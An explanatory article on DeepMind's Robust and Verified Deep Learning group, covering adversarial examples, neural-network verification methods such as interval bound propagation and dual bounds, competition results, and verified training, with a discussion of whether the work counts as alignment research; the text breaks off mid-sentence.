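# DeepMind's robustness and verification research, and whether it was alignment work

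## What the group worked on and why its label is disputed

The Robust and Verified Deep Learning group was a research team at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. From 2018 its members, under Pushmeet Kohli, published work on how neural networks behave on their worst inputs. A neural network is a program that learns its task from examples, and engineers usually judge one by its average score on examples held back from training. That average doesn't show whether the network fails badly on some inputs. The group studied whether such inputs exist and whether anyone can prove that they don't.

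People disagree about what to call the group's work. DeepMind presented it as safety research, and the group sat beside colleagues who studied alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. But security researchers also study the group's usual test case, a picture altered to fool a classifier, and much of the group's vocabulary (bugs, testing, verification) comes from software engineering.

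### Adversarial examples and the worst case

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a post on DeepMind's website, illustrates the problem with a photograph of a three-toed sloth. An image classifier, a network that assigns a label to a picture, labels the photograph correctly with more than 99% confidence. When faint, carefully calculated noise is added, the classifier labels it "race car", again with more than 99% confidence. A person sees the same sloth in both pictures. The noise changes no pixel value by more than 0.0078 on the usual scale of 0 to 1, which is about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

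The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The procedure that searches for such inputs is called an attack, or an adversary. In this literature an "adversary" is usually code, and the model's own developer may well be running it.

Researchers fix a perturbation radius, ε, which is the most that each input value may change. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) define the permitted inputs around a picture x₀ as all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ < ε, where ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference in any single pixel. These inputs form a box with one dimension per pixel. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the box has 784 dimensions and 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, so nobody can check every picture in it individually.

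A specification is a precise statement of what a model's outputs must satisfy for every input in a given set. Gowal and colleagues use specifications of the form

cᵀz + d ≤ 0 for every permitted input,

where z is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible labels, and c and d are numbers that express the property. To require that the sloth stay a sloth, take each wrong label in turn, put 1 in c at the wrong label and −1 at the right one, and set d to zero. The inequality then requires that the wrong label never outscore the right one, anywhere in the box. A single picture that breaks it refutes the specification. Nothing in the formula depends on how that picture came about: a saboteur may have prepared it, or a faulty camera may have produced it by bad luck.

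The gap between average and worst-case performance can be very large. Gowal and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it misread only 0.65% of the unaltered test images. Its error rose to 27.72% under attack at a radius of 0.1, and to 99.57% at a radius of 0.2.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the distinction in terms of loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Expected risk is the average loss over the data. Worst-case risk is the largest loss on any input that can occur, and it is the quantity to worry about where one failure would be a catastrophe. Unfortunately it is out of reach. Searching the whole input space could take time exponential in the number of dimensions, and the searcher would need to know the right answer everywhere,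 which is exactly what the model is supposed to supply. So they work with a substitute, the adversarial risk:

L = average over test examples (x, y) of [ the largest loss at any x′ within ε of x ].

If ε is small enough, the right label y does not change inside the box, so the search can go ahead without further knowledge. But L covers only the neighbourhoods of particular examples, so it is a lower bound on the worst-case risk. A model with a perfect score on L could still fail on a picture unlike any in the test set.

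### How attacks and proofs bracket the true error

Even this local quantity is hard to compute exactly. What researchers can do is approach it from both sides.

The attacked error is the share of test inputs on which a given attack succeeds or the model is already wrong. It is a lower bound on the true worst-case error, because every success is a concrete failing input that anyone can check. The true error can be higher, because an attack may miss inputs that would fail. Gowal and colleagues show this with an image of a handwritten eight. They ran a standard attack, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the loss, for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. The network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight, but an exhaustive search found another image within the same radius that the network classified as a two. Uesato and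 colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between its true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack finds.

Proof approaches the true error from above. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a specification holds for every permitted input, and the verified error is the share of test inputs for which it does not succeed. Many verifiers are sound but incomplete: they never accept a false property, but they may fail to prove a true one. The inputs without a proof are therefore a mixture of real failures and cases where the method was too crude or ran out of time. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a cruder method when the time ran out, and counted the image as a failure if that did not settle it either. This can only push the verified error up. Hence

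attacked error ≤ true worst-case error ≤ verified error.

For one of their networks, trained so that such proofs would succeed, the lower and upper bounds on the error are close. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, its attacked error was 2.11% and its verified error 2.23%, which leaves 12 of the 10,000 test images with unknown status. For the ordinary network at the same radius, the attacked error was 27.72% and the verifier could prove only trivial bounds, so the true error could be anywhere from 27.72% to 100%. Readers therefore need to know whether a robustness figure is an attacked or a verified error. A low attacked error is reassuring only if the attack was strong, whereas a low verified error holds for any later attack within the radius, though it is only useful if the test images are the ones that matter.

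### The group, its papers and its plan

Kohli came to DeepMind from Microsoft Research around 2017, going by *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview on the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The March 2019 post lists seven members of the group: Kohli, Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang. It also lists more than a dozen collaborators elsewhere in DeepMind.

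The group's name was not quite settled. In the interview, Robert Wiblin called it the "secure and robust AI team", while Kohli called it the "safe and robust AI team" and later the "machine learning safety team". The March post also had two titles. On DeepMind's main site the title was about eliminating bugs, and on the company's safety research blog it was *Towards Robust and Verified AI*.

That post is the closest the group came to a manifesto. It defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification and divides the work into testing, training and formal verification.

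Testing means searching systematically for inputs on which a model breaks its specification, before anyone deploys it. In early 2018, Uesato and colleagues tested image classifiers this way that others had reported as robust. Two further projects tested reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) searched for rare crashes and falls in simulators, and *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues) looked for mazes in which agents that usually navigate well fail.

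The second part, training, means producing models that both fit the data and satisfy a list of specifications. The group published *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* in May 2018 and, later that year, the work by Gowal and colleagues on interval bound propagation, which passes lower and upper limits for every unit through the network. Both methods use a computed bound on the worst case during training, so that the finished network is easier to verify.

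Formal verification, unlike testing, gives a guarantee for every input in the set. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, March 2018) framed verification as an optimisation problem of finding the largest violation of the specification, and computed an upper bound on its size. If the bound is not above zero, no violation exists. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (February 2019) dealt with properties that a linear inequality of the kind shown above cannot express.

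The three activities depend on one another more than the division suggests. Verifiers usually fail on networks that weren't trained with verification in mind, as happened with the ordinary MNIST network. Researchers can also conclude little from a failed proof until they have tried an attack on the same input.

### Its place in DeepMind's safety research

DeepMind already had a safety team with a longer horizon. Kohli described his own group and the "technical AGI safety team" as sister teams. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system able to take on more or less any intellectual task. Two of the safety team's publications mark out the territory next door:

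- Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built miniature environments in which an agent's reward may differ from a hidden measure of what its designers want.
- Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning the reward from a user's feedback and then training an agent to maximise it.

In September 2018 DeepMind gave all of this a common framework. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced a first post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, which sorted technical safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, used the same scheme to organise a workshop, and described specification as defining a system's purpose and robustness as designing the system to withstand perturbations. CSET, a Georgetown University policy institute that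 uses the same categories, says assurance seeks to establish that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system.

Krakovna's list puts verification and worst-case robustness under robustness. It puts reward hacking, where an agent earns its reward in a way that nobody wanted, under specification, along with side effects and preference learning. She intended the scheme to cover both near-term and long-term safety research. So the group was doing safety work by DeepMind's own classification, but in a different category from the colleagues who asked whether an agent's objective was the right one.

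In the 2018 framework, "specification" refers to the problem of making a system's stated purpose match what its designers want, but the group's papers use the word for a finished statement, such as the inequality about sloths, which the verifier takes as given. Proving that a network satisfies such a statement does not help solve the problem described in the framework.

### Three candidate labels

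Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, especially systems capable enough to do serious harm if they do not. In 2018 Leike and colleagues asked how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, which is broad enough to cover almost any malfunction. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues define misalignment more narrowly, as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, though they interpret "knowingly" broadly. If the system does not know that harm will follow, they call it a mistake, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

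Machine-learning security means protecting models from people who try to make them fail. ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, hosted a workshop called *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*. The workshop classed worst-case attacks and the defences against them, including certified defences, as security, and classed constraints, such as that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians, as safety.

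Reliability engineering aims to make failures rare and known in advance, whether or not anyone is trying to cause them. Another workshop, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* at NIPS, used almost the same phrase for its subject and listed adversaries among its concerns, alongside changed conditions and corrupted data. Shah and colleagues likewise hold that standard safety engineering, such as testing, suits cases without an adversary.

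The sloth example shows how far these labels overlap. The failure is a security problem if somebody added the noise to slip a picture past a filter, and a reliability problem if the noise came from a worn sensor. In either case, it is arguably an alignment failure on the 2018 definition, since the user wanted the right label. It is hardly one on the 2025 definition, because the classifier does not knowingly give the wrong label. The mathematics is the same throughout. The labels differ in the source of the failure, the kind of system at risk, and whether the specification captures something that its designers care about. The work was also presented at workshops on different topics. An early version of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* went to a 2018 workshop on security in machine learning, while Ruderman and colleagues presented their mazes at the workshop on safe machine learning that Krakovna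 helped to organise.

The group's work could be classed as alignment research, security research under a safety label, or reliability engineering, and different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of that question. Proofs and training experiments show which properties the methods could guarantee, and for what size of network. Attacks and simulator searches show what kinds of failure the methods uncover and whether it takes an opponent to cause them. The group's papers, posts and interviews record what its members intended, though the work may not have served that purpose. Outside researchers' judgments of the work depend partly on how they define alignment. Later use is the hardest evidence to interpret, since alignment researchers may adopt a tool built for something else or not use one built for them.

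## Proof: how bounds on a network's outputs are computed

The box around a picture holds far more pictures than anyone could check, so a proof has to deal with all of them at once. Dvijotham and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues both do this by turning the specification into a maximisation problem. For a specification cᵀz + d ≤ 0, they look for

v = the largest value of cᵀz + d over all permitted inputs.

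The specification holds if v is zero or less; otherwise the input that produces v is a counterexample. For a classifier, the margin cᵀz + d is a wrong label's score minus the true label's, so a positive margin means a wrong answer. Verifying a classifier of handwritten digits takes nine such calculations per image, one for each wrong label.

A verifier can compute an upper bound on v instead of v itself, and a bound of zero or less is enough for a proof.

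Computing v exactly is hard because of the network's activation functions. Each layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies an activation function to each result. The most common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If it were fixed which units were on (positive) and which were off, the network would be a linear function, and its maximum would be easy to find. But n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Practical verifiers therefore either compute a bound above v or run a search that may take very long.

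### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the bounding method that requires the least computation. It replaces each number in the network with an interval that is sure to contain it, and computes the intervals layer by layer.

Suppose that every input to a layer lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Write the centre of the interval as m = (u + l)/2 and its radius as r = (u − l)/2. Any permitted input then has the form m + e, where no entry of e is larger in size than the matching entry of r. The layer's linear part turns it into

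W(m + e) + b = (Wm + b) + We.

The term Wm + b doesn't depend on e, so it is the new centre. Each entry of We is a sum of weights times deviations. That sum is largest when every deviation is as big as possible and has the same sign as its weight, which makes each term |weight| × radius. Hence

new centre = Wm + b, new radius = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed. The activation function is simpler still. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, and the same goes for the other usual choices, so the new limits are just the function's values at the old ones. The whole procedure costs about as much as running the network twice.

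A network small enough to work through by hand shows both what IBP can do and where it fails. It has two inputs and two hidden units,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

and the unaltered input is (1, 0.5). Let the radius ε be 0.1. The centres are 0.5 for x₁ − x₂ and 1.5 for x₁ + x₂. Both radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Everything is positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and h₁ lies in [0.3, 0.7] and h₂ in [1.3, 1.7].

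Now let the true label's score be h₁ + h₂ and the rival's score be h₂. The true label's score is at least 1.6 and the rival's is at most 1.7, so the worst margin (rival minus true) is +0.1. This result is inconclusive because the calculation uses 1.7 for h₂ in the rival's score and 1.3 in the true label's, although it is the same unit in both.

Gowal and colleagues avoid this error by merging the last layer with the specification. The margin is a linear function of the last layer's inputs, so they compute its coefficients first (c′ = Wᵀc and d′ = cᵀb + d, where W and b are the last layer's weights and biases) and then substitute the intervals. Here the margin is h₂ − (h₁ + h₂) = −h₁, which is at most −0.3, so the specification is proved with very little extra computation.

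Merging only helps in the last layer, though. If we widen the radius to 0.3 and let h₂ be the true score and h₁ the rival's, the hidden intervals become [0, 1.1] for h₁ and [0.9, 2.1] for h₂. IBP then gives a worst margin of 1.1 − 0.9 = +0.2, with or without merging. Yet the network is never wrong in this box, where the true maximum margin is −0.4. When h₁ is on, the margin is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂, which is at most −0.4 because x₂ is at least 0.2. When h₁ is off, the margin is lower still.

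The mistake arises because IBP bounds each unit separately, even though the two units share their inputs. Within the box, h₁ equals 1.1 only when x₁ is 1.3, and h₂ equals 0.9 only when x₁ is 0.7. The only input that gives both values is (1, −0.1), which lies outside the box.

IBP is sound because its intervals contain every output the network can produce from the box, so a margin bound of zero or less proves the property. It is incomplete because the intervals also contain outputs the network cannot produce. These can prevent IBP from proving a true property, so the +0.2 is not evidence that the network fails.

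The slack tends to grow with depth, because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this effect incidentally in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), when they split verification across two graphics processors (GPUs) and had to fall back on IBP in parts of the network. On a digit classifier with four layers of 256 units, the final bounds differed from those of a tighter method by up to 5.64. On one with six layers, they differed by up to 792, which is probably far more than any real gap between two labels' scores. The bounds remained sound in both cases.

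So IBP is often useless for verifying an ordinary deep network. Gowal and colleagues were still interested in it because training can adapt a network until these crude intervals become tight.

### Exact search and linear relaxations

At the other extreme are complete methods, which always reach an answer if they have enough time. Gowal and colleagues took theirs from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU with input z between l < 0 and u > 0, and output h. A switch a, which must be 0 or 1, describes it exactly:

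h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 0, these constraints force h to be 0, and with a = 1, they force h to equal z. A unit whose interval lies entirely on one side of zero needs no switch. In the example at radius 0.3, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 1.1 and x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so only h₁ needs a switch. The maximum is −0.4 with h₁ on and at most −0.9 with it off, so the exact answer is −0.4.

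One switch variable creates two cases, and each further uncertain unit can double the number of cases. Gowal and colleagues call the number of these variables the critical bottleneck. It depends on the radius and the weights as much as on the network's size, so a large network with few uncertain units may be easier to verify than a small one with many.

A linear relaxation drops the requirement that the switch be 0 or 1 and lets it take any value in between. The allowed pairs (z, h) then fill a triangle, whose upper edge is the line

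h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This admits some impossible outputs, but the problem no longer branches, and ordinary linear programming can solve it. In the example the line is h₁ ≤ (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Subtracting h₂ = x₁ + x₂ leaves

margin ≤ −x₁/12 − 23x₂/12 + 11/120,

which is largest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals −0.35. So the linear relaxation proves the property that IBP could not. It is still a little worse than the truth, by 0.05. It does better than IBP because x₁ and x₂ stay in the formula to the end, and neither can take two values at once.

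General-purpose solvers are slow on large networks, so newer verifiers use specialized methods. CROWN, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe it, works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with a straight line above it and another below it, until the bound is a linear function of the input. α-CROWN then adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bound. Both methods use more computing resources than IBP, especially memory, because they carry large matrices of coefficients back through the layers.

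### DeepMind's dual approach

Dvijotham and colleagues reached the same kind of bound by a different route, known as Lagrangian duality. The idea is to stop insisting that the layers agree with one another and to charge for disagreement instead. For a network with one hidden layer, after merging, the calculation is

g(λ) = the largest value of cᵀReLU(z) + λᵀ(z − Wx − b),

where x ranges over the box and z over its intervals independently of x. (For simplicity d is zero here.) The list λ holds one number per unit, a multiplier, and works like a price on the difference between z and the value Wx + b that z ought to have.

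The value g(λ) is an upper bound on v for every λ, a property called weak duality. In any real run of the network, z equals Wx + b, so the term containing λ is zero and the expression equals the true margin. The maximisation covers every real run, along with many impossible combinations of values. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so g(λ) ≥ v. Many dual problems restrict the multipliers, and a choice that meets the restrictions is called a feasible solution. This formulation has no such restrictions, so every λ is feasible.

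The example at radius 0.3 shows how much the choice matters:

| Multipliers for (h₁, h₂) | Bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1.4 | true but useless |
| (0, 0) | +0.2 | same as IBP |
| (−1, 1) | −0.3 | proof |
| (−11/12, 1) | −0.35 | proof, best possible with this method |

When both multipliers are zero, disagreement carries no penalty and the calculation reduces to plain intervals. The best multipliers give the same figure as the linear relaxation because, as Dvijotham and colleagues prove, their problem for ReLU networks is the dual of a linear program that Ehlers published in 2017. Kohli and colleagues describe the improvement geometrically, as extra constraints that cut pieces off IBP's boxes.

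The best value is the same as before, but this method has other advantages. Separating the layers splits the maximisation into small problems with one unknown each. For a ReLU, each problem is solved by comparing the values at the two limits and at zero. Sigmoid and tanh, which are smooth activation functions, have similar formulas, so the method isn't limited to piecewise-linear networks, as most exact solvers of the time were. Finding good multipliers is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. The search can also stop at any time, because the multipliers it has found so far already give a valid bound. The group later trained a second network to propose multipliers, and a bad proposal makes the bound looser but still valid.

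In their experiments, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed 300 seconds for each pair of test image and target label. On image classifiers with smooth activations, their upper bounds on the error were close to the lower bounds found by an attack, for radii up to about two brightness steps. An earlier method by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang gave informative bounds only on the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units. Dvijotham's group also obtained what they believed were the first non-trivial bounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, though they admitted that the model itself was rather poor. Rival methods did better at much larger radii, on networks whose training had made them easy to verify.

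### Semidefinite relaxations

The earlier method used semidefinite programming, which can give much tighter bounds than a linear relaxation. A ReLU with input z and output h can be written without separate cases as h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The last condition contains products of unknowns. A semidefinite relaxation collects these products in a matrix and treats its entries as new unknowns. It requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues, which is true of any matrix of actual products. This captures how units vary together, which a separate triangle for each unit doesn't do. But the matrix has a row and a column for every unit, so it quickly becomes too large for a computer's memory.

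DeepMind's later work used duality again to avoid the problem. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) describes an algorithm that never stores the full matrix. It computes each step with forward and backward passes through the network, and its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of units. The researchers tested it on two networks trained without verification in mind. The share of test images with a proof rose from 1% to 88% on MNIST, and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10.

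Those figures show that a failed proof does not necessarily mean a network is fragile. A reader who had only the older bound might have thought the MNIST network fragile on nearly every image, but most of the missing proofs were missing because of the verifier's limitations.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The best current tools combine linear relaxations with exact search, in a method called branch and bound. They compute a quick bound, and if that is inconclusive, they pick a ReLU that could be on or off, split the problem into those two cases, and bound each one again. GPUs make this practical because they can process thousands of cases in parallel.

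An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares such tools on common hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 25 test sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven teams, thirteen tools and 30 test sets. α,β-CROWN, a university tool that uses the methods just described, won the 2026 competition. Its developers cite a 2018 paper that Kohli wrote with Rudy Bunel and others for branch and bound. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, finished a close second.

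α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The problems range from toy controllers to a full-size image classifier, so this overall rate is a poor guide to its performance on any particular kind of network. Its results on some of the test sets are below.

| Test set | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
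| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first studied the ACAS Xu networks, some properties took days to check and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of under two minutes per problem.

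α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters. The properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and the smaller changes probably leave few units uncertain. The result therefore doesn't show that a verifier can handle any network of that size at any useful radius.

The results on vision transformers suggest the opposite. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The ones tested were tiny, with two or three layers, and the radius was a single brightness step, but the winner still left 77 of 200 problems unsolved. The α,β-CROWN team, which contributed this test set, had deliberately made it hard by removing images that a standard attack could break and those that a simple verifier could easily prove robust.

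Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this is weak evidence that it is reliable. The selection had removed nearly all the known failures, so a tool that answered "proved" every time, whether or not it had a proof, would probably have got the same score. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose unsound verifiers. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT received penalties for ten wrong or unsupported answers.

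Even networks trained to be robust can take a long time to check. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed a test set of such networks, first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 5% of them, and on 14% of those for one widened CIFAR-10 network. The competition used 60 of the properties, chosen to include many slow ones, and the winner settled 38.

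Memory is also a limit, because standard bound calculations need the weights and the coefficient matrices on one GPU. In a test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a network with about 4 gigabytes of weights needed 27 gigabytes of memory at its peak. Splitting the work between two GPUs halved the peak on each, but during branch and bound the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN used more memory than the weights.

Verifiers can't yet handle whole language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted verifiers to models of up to about two billion parameters, but had to check each layer separately because the verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". For each layer they drew a new region around the values that altered sentences produced there, so each proof applies to only one layer and doesn't carry over to everything that the original sentences could lead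 to. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar limit for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with twelve layers and 124 million parameters, which is much smaller than the models in commercial use. At a radius of 0.001, the paper's method certified 47.9% of 480 checks on GPT-2's second attention layer, compared with 0.2% for CROWN.

### What a proof covers

A bound of zero or less mathematically rules out every violation in the box, but the verifier is a program and may have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and several tools still lost points. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and the winner received one, on a test set designed to hide counterexamples from verifiers. Many verifiers also model the network in exact arithmetic, while a computer running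 it rounds at every step, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may fail when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

The proof covers only inputs inside the box. Just outside it, at (1, −0.1), the small network above gives 1.1 to the rival label and 0.9 to the true one, which is an error if the true label still applies there. This is the combination that made IBP fail at radius 0.3. The proof is correct for the radius it covers, but it doesn't reveal this error.

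How much this matters depends on the size of the set. In one of the competition's test sets, the images come from a simulated camera that moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Even a complete proof for a movement that small covers almost nothing a robot would encounter. Another test set uses control systems with two to six inputs, and its specifications cover the entire bounded range of states. α,β-CROWN settled all twelve problems in that test set, on networks of at most about 4,000 parameters.

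For image classifiers, the input sets are always small neighbourhoods of particular pictures, so a new photograph needs a new proof. Since nobody has labelled that photograph, a verifier can show at most that the network gives the same label throughout the neighbourhood, and that label may be wrong.

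## Training experiments: making networks whose robustness can be proved

Interval bounds are usually too wide to prove anything about an ordinary deep network. Verified training keeps this simple verifier and changes the network instead. At each training step, researchers compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss and adjust the weights to lower it.

Before DeepMind's work, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had trained networks on bounds from the dual of a linear program, the same family of bounds that the multipliers λ produced in the worked example above. Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev had compared several shapes for enclosing a layer's possible values. The simplest, a box, amounts to IBP. Gowal and colleagues found that with the right loss and a gradual start, the loosest bound produced the best networks in most of their tests, although earlier results had seemed to show that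 tighter bounds were worth the extra computation.

### The loss and its two schedules

IBP gives an interval for each label's score. From these intervals, Gowal and colleagues build a set of worst-case scores by taking the lower limit for the true label and the upper limit for each wrong one. These scores are at least as bad as those of any picture in the box, though no single picture has to produce all of them.

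The scores then go into cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers:

ℓ = log(1 + the sum, over wrong labels, of exp(wrong score − true score)).

This is close to zero when the true label is far ahead. When a wrong label is ahead, the loss grows roughly in proportion to its lead. The full training loss is a weighted average,

L = κ · ℓ(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case scores),

where κ lies between 0 and 1. The first part measures how well the network labels the unaltered picture, and the second is a ceiling on the loss anywhere in the box. In practice the researchers merge the last layer with the specification, as they do in proofs, and bound the score differences directly.

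During training, κ falls steadily from 1, which is ordinary training, while ε rises from 0 to the full training radius. Gowal and colleagues recommend a final κ of 1/2, though according to their appendix, they also tried 0 and kept whichever worked better. On MNIST they trained for 60,000 steps, with 2,000 of ordinary training, then 10,000 in which both values changed, and the rest at the final settings. On CIFAR-10, both values changed over 50,000 of the 100,000 steps. They often trained at a larger final radius than they meant to test, such as 0.2 for a test at 0.1 on MNIST.

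The gradual increase in ε was essential. When Gowal and colleagues left it out on MNIST with a radius of 0.4, no network learned the task, and the best reached 11.35% accuracy. A network that labels every image a one would get the same score, because 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images show a one.

Training with a full-sized box from the start could produce a network that gives the same output for every input. With random weights, the intervals widen at every layer, and the worst-case loss mostly reflects their width. The quickest way to narrow them is to make the output constant, which reduces its interval to zero width. If the box starts as a single point, the network can first learn to tell digits apart and then adjust as the box grows. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) give a similar explanation in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. They say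 the bounds are so loose early in training that the optimiser has difficulty reducing the worst-case loss.

The other refinements mattered less. In the same series of tests, Gowal and colleagues compared their version with one that used an earlier loss function and did not merge the last layer. Over ten runs, their version lowered the median error that IBP could guarantee from 30.09% to 24.94% for the smallest network and from 18.32% to 16.33% for the largest.

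### What the experiments found

Gowal and colleagues trained three convolutional networks, which pass small filters across a picture, with about 8,300, 47,000 and 230,000 hidden units. The largest had 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and far more hidden units than any network others had verified. They measured verified error with the exact solver, limited to ten minutes per image. This makes the test fairer, because a network tends to do well when checked with the kind of bound it was trained on.

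The table shows their main results beside the earlier figures they cite. The last two columns show the error on unaltered pictures after verified training and after standard training.

| Data and radius | Earlier verified error | Verified error with IBP training | Attacked error with IBP training | Ordinary error with IBP training | Ordinary error with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
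| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% | 2.11% | 1.06% | 0.65% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 6.12% | 1.66% | 0.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% | 45.09% | 29.84% | 16.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 65.23% | 50.51% | 16.66% |

The earlier figures come from different networks and mostly from weaker verifiers, so not all of the improvement is due to better training. When Gowal and colleagues retrained networks with Wong and Kolter's method and checked them with the exact solver, the verified error on MNIST at 0.1 was 3.01%, which roughly halves IBP's gain. At 0.3 the retrained networks did much worse than IBP, with a verified error of 26.92%. (The 19.32% in the table comes from a different method, by Kai Xiao and others, which trains networks to leave fewer ReLUs uncertain.) On CIFAR-10, the DeepMind group's learned verifier, published in May 2018, had already reached a verified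 error of 73.33% at the slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255.

IBP did worse than Wong and Kolter's method in one case, CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Gowal and colleagues say that Wong and Kolter's method is generally more effective at small radii. That makes sense, because few ReLUs are uncertain in a small box, so a linear relaxation is nearly exact. IBP's error from treating units separately shrinks only in proportion to the radius in a small box. The true range of outputs shrinks at the same rate, so the error stays about the same relative to that range.

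IBP was also much faster than the other two methods of training robust networks. For the smallest network on MNIST, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. Adversarial training, which looks for failures with an attack and trains on them, took 8.5 seconds, and Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes. The speed let the DeepMind researchers use larger networks and try more settings. Even so, their CIFAR-10 runs needed 3,200 passes through the data on 32 cores of Google's specialised processors.

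### How a network adapts to a loose bound

After training, IBP alone could prove nearly as much as the exact solver. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it guaranteed an error of at most 68.44%, compared with 67.96% for the solver. On MNIST at 0.3, the figures were 8.21% and 8.05%. The gap was widest on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, at 55.88% and 49.98%. Gowal and colleagues call the close match surprising. Training had produced weights for which IBP's imprecision hardly mattered, though the method itself had not become more precise.

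The small network from the previous section shows how this can happen. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where h₂ is the true label's score and h₁ the rival's. Around the input (1, 0.5) with radius 0.3, IBP gives a worst margin of +0.2, although the true worst margin is −0.4. Now change the weights so that
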